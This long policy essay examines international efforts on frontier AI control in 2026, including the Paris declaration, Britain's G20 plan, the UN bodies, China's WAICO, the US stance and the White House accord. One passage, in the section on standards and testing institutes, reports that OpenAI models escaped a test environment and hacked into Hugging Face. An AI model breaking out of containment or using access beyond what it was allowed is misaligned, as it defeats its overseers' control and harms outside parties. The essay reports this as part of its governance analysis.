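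The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September names leaders or ministers from 20 states and the president of the European Commission. The states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. The list was still open, so another government may have joined overnight.

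Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. In France, Le Monde Informatique reported this under the headline *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The absence of France, the United Kingdom and Japan was awkward for a middle-power initiative, because they are among the few countries outside the United States and China with substantial AI industries.

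### The Paris declaration

All three signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, with about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also gives the full text and a list of signatories.

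One of the signatories' three commitments is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public repository.

They also affirmed that everyone involved in AI is accountable according to their role. Governments recognised a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of, and to be able to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They acknowledged the danger that users will remove the safeguards from models with downloadable weights.

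The third commitment is to share information and build early-warning systems. The signatories want to classify incidents in the same way and report serious ones quickly between governments, between companies and from companies to governments. Governments will also offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

According to the Dutch ministry, nine states and nine companies signed. The states were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and including the Japanese company Sakana AI. The two lists came out on the same day, and it is not clear why they differ.

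The coalition does not yet have a stable membership. Only five states signed both the September call and the Paris declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Germany, Australia, Singapore and twelve other signatories of the call did not sign the declaration. In the campaign for a nuclear ban, by contrast, each joint statement had more supporters than the one before. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Paris declaration came out of a single meeting and calls for more detailed work.

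The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion. Three of the most important American developers signed without their government. This is perhaps the meeting's most interesting result for supporters of a middle-power coalition, who usually assume that they can reach these companies only through the US government. However, the companies' promises are voluntary, and a later management could drop them.

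CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, criticised the declaration as too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The wording supports both criticisms. Developers will maintain a way to shut a model down, but the signatories have not agreed how dangerous a model must be before it is shut down, so each company decides for itself. Developers will also support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which they again judge for themselves. In the declaration's defence, governments could hardly agree on a limit before they had comparable test results, which the common framework is meant to produce.

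### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to get an international agreement on AI. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). He then told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI at the centre of the presidency and seek common global principles and standards (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026).

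Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a planned "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
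4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, will publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered other countries the institute's help. That offer may be Britain's most useful contribution, because few governments can test a frontier model themselves.

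Even Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute had just told him that self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Yet Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government is putting an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from parliament. If the G20 talks stall, Britain could end 2027 with neither an agreement nor a law.

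The G20 is also an odd place for a coalition that wants to start without the leading powers. Both are members, and G20 leaders normally issue statements by consensus, so either power can weaken the compact or refuse it. Eight of the G20's 19 countries signed the September call or the Paris declaration. The eleven that signed neither include India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Korea. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles, and calls the British plan a "coalition of the willing". If that means Britain would go ahead with whichever states agreed, the plan would be closer to the middle-power view than a compact of the whole G20 would be.

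Norway and Britain promised to cooperate on AI security and international governance in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), issued three days after the Paris meeting. Norway will also make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

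### How far this is from a negotiating mandate

Each of the AI initiatives of late 2026 lacks at least one element of a mandate, unlike the General Assembly's 2016 resolution on nuclear weapons.

| Element of a mandate | September call | Paris declaration | British G20 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | An institution for standards, verification and convening states | Evaluation, accountability and incident reporting for frontier models | Four guardrails |
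| Forum | UN members, using existing mechanisms; no specific body | No negotiating forum; technical work in existing networks | The G20 |
| Deadline | None | None | Leaders' summit in November 2027 |
| Legal aim | None; states "explore" | None; signatories "commit", but in a declaration | A "compact" of unstated legal status |

The September call comes closest in subject, because an institution that can verify compliance would probably need a treaty. But states could set up a weaker body through a non-binding General Assembly resolution. The signatories did not define a frontier model or a capability threshold, so delegates would argue about both from the first day.

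The Paris declaration uses firmer language than the September call but has a less ambitious institutional aim. Its signatories "commit" to a good deal of practical work, but they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with reporting incidents. They cite the September call as groundwork but don't repeat its request for an international institution. A state that wanted a treaty therefore had somewhat less to build on in November than in September, although France, Japan and Britain had joined the signatories.

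Only the British plan has both a forum and a date, but it is one host government's intention, and the other G20 members have not adopted it. None of the three initiatives is meant to produce a legally binding instrument.

The sponsors of the September call could turn it into a mandate with fairly small changes to the text. They would have to name a conference, set a date, and replace "explore creating" with a decision to negotiate a binding agreement. They would presumably lose some signatories, and the number lost would be a useful test of the coalition. Norway itself voted against the nuclear mandate in 2016, which is a reason to doubt that the coalition would stay together.

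### The objection that middle powers lack weight

Neither the September call nor the Paris declaration penalises the United States or China for staying out, and sceptics doubt that middle powers could do so. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in an interview that a country without economic leverage could do very little if a dominant AI power wanted its land or resources. He would like middle powers to build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. Forethought, a research organisation, advises against this in its newsletter because catching up with the United States seems very hard. It recommends that middle powers instead secure access to American AI, build up industries such as robotics and semiconductors, and make sure that a future superintelligence refuses to crush them.

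Leicht and Forethought disagree about whether middle powers should build models, but both say they should gain leverage first. Under either plan, a middle power would spend the next few years investing, and under Forethought's it would also be bargaining with Washington. That would make it reluctant to join a coalition that penalised American companies.

The United Arab Emirates already has this problem. It signed the September call and was also the first foreign partner in Stargate, a large American data centre project. Chatham House describes it as dependent on US technology, but also as a valued partner with bargaining power of its own. The agreement designed by the Conjecture and ControlAI researchers would require it to restrict imports of American AI services, which its government seems very unlikely to do.

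The coalition's population is also too small for that agreement. At least 24 states signed the September call, the Paris declaration or both. Together they produce roughly a quarter of the world's GDP at market exchange rates, which would meet the first condition. But they have only about 9 per cent of the world's people, less than half of what the agreement requires. India alone would make up the difference, but it may not want to join. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) studies India, South Korea and Singapore as swing states in AI governance and finds that they keep their options open by delaying, hedging and aligning selectively with competing powers. These states can help rival systems converge, but a binding agreement with sanctions would remove much of the ambiguity they benefit from.

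Washington could also make offers or threats to each member separately, and the first to leave might get the best terms. When a reader raised this with the Conjecture and ControlAI researchers, one of them conceded that they had not had time to address it in the first version. The suggested remedy was heavy penalties for leaving, which might hold a coalition together but would also discourage governments from joining. The researcher thought that in the end only deep conviction about the danger of superintelligence would keep members in.

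The researchers reply that the general charge of weakness applies to middle powers acting alone, and that their agreement places little burden on members until enough states have signed to have real weight. A few members could also slow the superpowers by withholding chips or equipment, although the researchers expect the superpowers to replace those supplies within a few years. They are less confident that some middle powers' nuclear arsenals would help. A superpower might not believe a nuclear threat over a research programme, because the threat would have no clear trigger and no smaller steps before catastrophe.

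Their reply works best if the coalition forms early. The researchers accept that a superpower expecting superintelligence soon might tolerate complete economic isolation for a chance at total victory. After what the AI Security Institute told Burnham in November, a plan that needs years to recruit populous countries and build economic pressure looks less promising than it did in 2025.

But a coalition needs much less power to open negotiations than to enforce a halt. The states that voted for the nuclear ban treaty could not coerce the nuclear powers, yet they still obtained a mandate to negotiate. Middle powers could do the same for AI by agreeing on definitions, thresholds and a draft treaty that the United States and China could join later. In the meantime, the draft would not restrain the leading developers unless they extended the voluntary promises that some of them made in Paris. But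 it would be ready if the two countries became more willing to negotiate.

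## The view that the United Nations should convene all states

Some people would start negotiations at the United Nations, where all 193 member states can take part from the first day. If a few governments write the treaty instead, they must later win over governments that had no say in it. China's government also officially favours starting at the United Nations.

One argument for the UN is that AI's risks reach every country. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users. Countries with no AI developers would suffer that harm too.

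The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that AI could threaten humanity's existence. He said everyone acknowledged the need for AI governance, "but where is the action?" (New Vision, *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief*, 2026). In an open letter a week later, he called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026).

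Supporters also think that only a universal forum can make the rules legitimate. Camelli and de Mooij accept that the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, can move faster on technical standards. But 118 countries have no part in the existing international initiatives on AI governance. Two people who were involved in the UN's AI advisory body argue in the National University of Singapore's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or a few powerful states. Legitimacy also matters in practice because a developer could escape a limit on training by moving to a country outside the treaty, and a government that helped write the rules is presumably less likely to accept such a developer.

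The last argument is that most countries will want access to advanced AI in return for accepting a limit on chips or training. Such a limit would affect them little today, but it could stop them from ever catching up. At the UN, they are numerous enough to insist on that access.

### What the UN bodies can do

The UN has two bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their powers come from resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution also gives the Secretary-General some duties.

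| | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Assess existing research in an annual report and shorter briefs; update the General Assembly up to twice a year | Prescribe policy; cover military AI |
| Global Dialogue | Discuss cooperation and share practices for up to two days a year; issue a co-chairs' summary | Negotiate a treaty; cover military AI |
| Secretary-General | Recommend the Panel's members; provide staff within existing resources | Authorise treaty negotiations; abolish the Dialogue |

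The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, so American and Chinese experts cannot dominate it. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the Panel's preliminary report found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary. It also found a lack of robust ways to evaluate autonomous AI agents.

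A panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy can still help to start negotiations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change began work in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990, and that December the General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate treaty. However, the Assembly had asked the climate panel to suggest elements for a possible convention, and it has not asked the AI Panel for anything similar.

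The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested aiming by 2027 for "minimum viable interoperability", which Chatham House explains as shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. These proposals would not bind the United States or China, but they would give treaty negotiators a common vocabulary, which they will need whoever convenes them.

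States made the military exclusion explicit in June 2025, in the draft described in Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The exclusion is a serious restriction because the same general-purpose model can serve a hospital and an army. A body confined to civilian AI therefore could not negotiate a limit on all large training runs, and states would have to change its terms or use another body.

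### Whether the Dialogue can lead to a mandate

Neither body can open treaty negotiations on its own authority. But resolution 79/325 does lay out a route by which their work will reach the General Assembly, which can:

1. The second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance.
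2. These understandings feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first decided to create the two bodies.
3. During that review, in the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference.

Governments could use the consultations to name a treaty on advanced AI as a priority, and the review to authorise talks. But they are not obliged to do either. They could instead agree only on a general statement about cooperation, and the Assembly could let the Dialogue lapse. Without waiting for the review, a group of states could act more directly by proposing a separate resolution with a negotiating mandate, as six governments did for nuclear weapons in 2016.

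The Secretary-General can make either outcome more likely, mainly by speaking publicly, convening experts and deciding which work gets staff and attention. António Guterres set up the advisory body whose 2024 report recommended both a panel and a dialogue. In 2023 he also called for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026, but in November 2026 governments agreed only to start developing rules.

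Guterres is stepping down after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical. Chatham House points out that a new Secretary-General could give the Dialogue a lower priority but could not abolish it alone, because the General Assembly created it.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

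Campaigners had asked the UN for much faster action. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for. According to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*, three organisations coordinated it: the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, The Future Society and CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris declaration. Supporters included the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos. The call suggests areas for prohibition, including lethal autonomous weapons, AI systems that copy themselves and the use of AI in nuclear command, but does not contain a draft law.

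As of 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaigners' deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines. They had only the plan to draw up rules on autonomous weapons and had taken no comparable step on self-replication. The General Assembly could still adopt a negotiating mandate in December, as it did for nuclear weapons in 2016, but a mandate would only begin the work that the campaigners wanted finished by the deadline.

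Fifteen months was a short time for reaching a global agreement, and the deadline probably served mainly to pressure governments. It has had some effect on what UN officials ask for. Almost a year after the launch, Türk called for agreed international red lines in his speech to the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also wanted independent verification and common safety limits (Arete News, 2026, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*). Later in September, leaders at the General Assembly called for pacing, coordination and capacity-building. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed this but said the situation required practical solutions.

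A red line such as a ban on self-replicating AI should be easier to agree on than the limits on computation in MIRI's draft, because delegates can understand it without technical training. But it is harder to check, because an inspector can count chips but would have to test a model to find out whether it can copy itself.

Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü (2026), two supporters of the call, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published on 17 September, that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson, a former president of Ireland, had already argued for a universal process in 2024, after the AI summit in Seoul. Writing for The Elders, a group of former leaders, she said that voluntary agreements between companies and a few nations were not enough, and asked for "binding, globally agreed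 regulations".

The two precedents differ in strength. The nuclear system includes inspections, although some states never joined it. The World Health Organization's regulations require almost all states to report dangerous outbreaks, but the organisation cannot inspect without a state's consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention, whose enforcement body Üzümcü headed, is a better example than either. Nearly every state, including the United States, Russia and China, accepts the same ban and inspections, which shows that a universal treaty can bind the great powers equally. However, the negotiations were slow, taking more than a decade, and they dealt with weapons that the superpowers had become willing to give up.

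### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam also signed on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, according to a foreign ministry spokesman cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

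The founding agreement is a treaty that sets up an organisation. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) summarises its aims as promoting cooperation and global governance and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, describes a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any state can join. The organisation's priorities are, in order, building AI capacity in developing countries, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN. Neither summary mentions limits on what developers may build.

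WAICO is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)), making China the first member to do so. In the summer, the organisation had not yet settled its leadership.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 members have nearly half the world's population. The true share is closer to 40 per cent, and about 23 per cent without China. That is still far more than the 9 per cent in the states that signed the September call or the Paris declaration. But the membership is weak because few members apart from China have much AI industry, and the United States, the European Union's members, Japan and India are not members.

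It is too early to be sure whether WAICO will compete with the UN or help it. Guterres evidently hoped it would help. He attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). SESEC is more wary and asks whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

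WAICO and the UN Dialogue will probably compete on training and technology, since WAICO has a powerful sponsor and the Dialogue has no new money from the UN's regular budget. They have less to compete over on a treaty, because neither has a mandate to negotiate one. WAICO could instead help China gather votes in the General Assembly, where its 38 members make up about a fifth of the total. Whether that would help a treaty on advanced AI depends on what China wants from one, and China has so far not proposed to limit its own developers.

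### What developing countries want in return

Developing countries ask first for computing power. Citing the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, Camelli and de Mooij report that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no such centres. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, who co-chaired the first Dialogue, told Global Issues that developing countries fear they may never catch up. His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said that some are still struggling with internet connections and basic public infrastructure.

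They also want capacity, meaning trained people, research and public institutions that can use AI. The General Assembly included this in resolution 79/325, which directs the Dialogue towards "capacity gaps" and high-performance computing. They want a vote as well, a demand Guterres expressed in Shanghai when he said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table."

These demands make a treaty more expensive. The precedent is again the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises help with civilian nuclear technology. Camelli and de Mooij suggest an equivalent for AI, with regional computing hubs, datasets in many languages, and a trust fund or a system of credits. The fund would be voluntary, so rich countries could endorse it without paying in. The United States and China have the most to offer, so negotiators would again face the problem of persuading those two governments.

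Sharing computing power also makes it harder to limit, because each new data centre is another site to monitor. A useful regional hub would be far above the size at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring, but the draft permits large clusters under supervision. A hub could therefore give a region computing power and give inspectors a place to check how people use it, provided that the host countries trusted the inspectors. Those countries would be more likely to trust inspectors they had helped to choose, so the demand for a vote may be easier to meet than it first appears.

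Developing countries can also get some of what they want without a treaty. Xi promised support over the next five years, but reports differ on what it includes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists 5,000 research projects, while Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) lists 5,000 training places. Chatham House recommends that countries pool their computing resources, and notes that Brazil's AI plan already supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. The more developing countries obtain this way, the less they need to accept limits in exchange for access. A treaty's sponsors would have to offer something better, such as a guaranteed share of computing power that no supplier could withdraw for political reasons.

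### Slow talks and rival blocs

The UN's record on AI is the best evidence against starting there. In September 2024, states decided to create the Panel and the Dialogue. They negotiated the terms from January to August 2025 and held the first Dialogue in July 2026, almost 22 months after the decision. It lasted two days and had no power to bind anyone. Even after Covid-19, members of the World Health Organization needed more than three years to adopt a pandemic agreement.

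The other complaint is that blocs would bring their rivalries into the negotiations. Camelli and de Mooij, who favour the UN, expect the major powers to use the Dialogue to compete for influence over standards and institutions. China now has WAICO, and the United States leads Pax Silica, a grouping concerned with AI and its supply chains. Delegates who disagree about human rights or technology exports could spend years on those subjects before they discussed the danger from advanced AI.

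Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, calls the UN "notoriously ineffective" and proposes a separate organisation whose only initial task would be to prevent global catastrophe. Its founding text would leave out human rights and other values on which states differ. Major AI companies would be members alongside governments. Bayer argues that international bodies work best when they control something everyone needs, as the International Monetary Fund controls loans. The new organisation would therefore oversee the interfaces through which other software uses powerful AI models, and could have access suspended for anyone who broke the rules.

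This is an ingenious way to give an organisation some power, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. Governments would have a veto over the basic standards, so any one of them could still hold up the rest. Controlling interfaces would also do little about a dangerous model that a company used only internally. A body with such a narrow purpose would offer nothing on computing power or capacity, which most governments say they want.

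Supporters of the UN can reply that universal forums are slow mainly when states have not decided what they want. The conference on the nuclear ban finished its treaty quickly once it had a mandate. This is only partly convincing, because most opponents of that treaty did not take part. A conference on AI would lose much of its purpose without the United States and China, but their participation would make it slower.

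The objection about blocs seems weaker. No state, including the United States and China, forced a vote on resolution 79/325. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa belong to WAICO and also signed the September call for control of frontier models. If they sponsored a resolution with Norway and Finland, other governments would find it harder to dismiss the text as a Chinese or Western project.

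## The view that a binding treaty should not be negotiated now

Some opponents of an AI treaty reject international control of the technology altogether and would presumably still reject it in ten years. Others could accept a treaty later but expect talks that open now to produce bad rules or none. A government that wants to start negotiations should find out which kind of opponent it faces, because an objection to timing can disappear when circumstances change.

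Starting too early carries risks. States spent more than six years negotiating a way to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed when the United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the parties did not set up another group to work on the subject until 2022. A failed negotiation on AI could cause a similar delay. Even if the talks succeeded, the treaty could end up regulating systems that were no longer in use by the time it took effect.

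### The US government's position

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the passage transcribed in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI* (2026). His main reason was the race with China. He said that whoever wins in AI "wins", and that the United States was leading "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He also said he would not stifle a technology that he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

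Trump also doubted the danger, and said that the people who now predict that AI will kill everyone once predicted the same of global warming. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, points out that the 2018 UN climate report Trump referred to made no such prediction.

Trump said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to", but a few sentences later he promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in". The speech leaves unclear what controls he would accept at home, but he clearly wants the decision to stay in Washington. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council a year earlier that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

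The UN Secretary-General's proposal that morning was much milder than a scheme to control AI. António Guterres wanted the leading countries to share information on new safety risks and called for a multilateral framework for managing them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

The administration does take part in international work on AI when the subject is growth. Under the American presidency of the G20, a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September issued a text that opens with productivity, competitiveness and scientific progress (reproduced in G20 Research Group, *The AI Prosperity Compact*, 2026). The United States also agreed to a dialogue with China, though Trump said a week later that he had not wanted to do anything, "because we're leading".

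A more careful version of Trump's argument about the lead is that limits on frontier AI would hurt the United States more than any other country, because it has the most to limit. The US government might also find it harder to cheat than China's would, because American companies face courts, journalists and whistleblowers. And if a treaty created an international body that could tighten the rules by majority vote, the United States might be bound by limits it had voted against.

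These grounds justify delay only if a treaty would shrink the American lead and American law can deal with the dangers without one. Both conditions are doubtful. Scher and colleagues estimate that the lead over the nearest Chinese company is only around six months. A limit that both countries observed would tend to preserve that lead, although China could use the time to improve its chips. American law has little power over a system that a Chinese company builds in China.

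The objection about sovereignty is weak against MIRI's draft, which gives the United States a veto, and stronger against a UN agency run by majority vote.

Some of the companies whose lead the policy protects have asked for a slower pace. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September asking developers to slow down and give independent evaluators complete access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown. Amodei addressed his essay to companies and did not ask for a treaty, but it is harder to argue that restraint would ruin American developers when several of them are asking for it.

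### The White House accord

The administration prefers voluntary arrangements with companies. In May 2026 it agreed with three of them that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test early versions of their models before release (giga.law, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the administration settled on a wider voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it. On 9 September a group of advocacy organisations sent the president a letter asking for its release (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

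The next arrangement was a public accord, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI, though the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*.

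In the accord, the companies promised four voluntary steps, including putting "robust internal controls" in place, having an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and forming a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open whether the steps will later become law.

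On 3 December the White House and the six companies set dates, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will check that models do not get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
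- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying with the accord.

If the companies keep to the dates, the auditors will be in place about three months after the signing, much less time than the UN took to hold its first dialogue on AI. The accord also covers most of the leading American developers, though not Microsoft.

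But each company hires its own auditor, and the reported terms contain no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores a bad report. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The companies were also already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

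Treaty advocates' main objection is that a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes expensive. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Governments can reverse their measures too. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report their largest training runs, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

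States can also leave treaties, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. But the treaty required the United States to give six months' notice and state its reasons, which gave other governments time to respond. A company may be able to drop a voluntary commitment without telling anyone.

### The case for standards, national laws and testing institutes

Kerry, Meltzer, Renda and Wyckoff (2025) oppose a central AI institution because they think AI changes too quickly, and raises too many different problems, for one new body to govern it well. In *Network Architecture for Global AI Policy*, they argue for a distributed system in which governments, standards bodies and research institutes work in overlapping networks and revise their methods as they learn.

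Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, because companies and public institutions are slow to change how they work, however quickly the models improve. They also think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They therefore want governments to favour what they call resilience, meaning measures that help in many possible futures, such as stronger cyber defences, better incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

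Narayanan and Kapoor's argument counts against most proposed treaties on superintelligence, which would limit the most capable AI to a few organisations or stop people from building it. They think such restrictions would become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They also warn that if only a few organisations control powerful AI, a failure in one of them does more damage, and society gets less practice at defending itself.

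There is some evidence that smaller measures move faster. California's legislature took up a frontier AI bill in January 2025, and the governor had signed it by the end of September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, though. National testing institutes formed an international network in November 2024 and carried out three joint testing exercises by the following July. China was not a member, so the network gave the institutes no access to Chinese developers.

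Standards can be slow to develop. European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing the technical standards for the EU's AI Act.

On this view, waiting makes sense if the harm from AI arrives gradually enough for regulators to see it and correct their mistakes. The events of 2026 can be read as evidence for or against waiting. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Nothing irreversible happened and developers learned from it, which is roughly how resilience is supposed to work. But the UN's scientific panel studied the incident and, Borenstein reports, warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Resilience depends on recovering and learning, so it is of little use against harm of that kind.

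In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with waiting for a technology to settle. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are obvious, industries and governments depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. If Collingridge is right, the uncertainty that makes a treaty hard to write today is also a sign that complying with one would still cost little.

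Negotiators can allow for some uncertainty by putting numbers in an annex that a technical body can update, but they would still have to agree on which models the treaty covers. The testing institutes could help by producing comparable measurements while the negotiations are under way.

### Informal diplomacy before formal talks

Scientists and former officials can discuss subjects that serving diplomats would have to avoid. They do not speak for their governments, so they can admit doubts, explain how their side thinks and drop an idea without anybody losing face. On this view, governments that go straight to formal talks will state hard positions in public and then be unable to change them.

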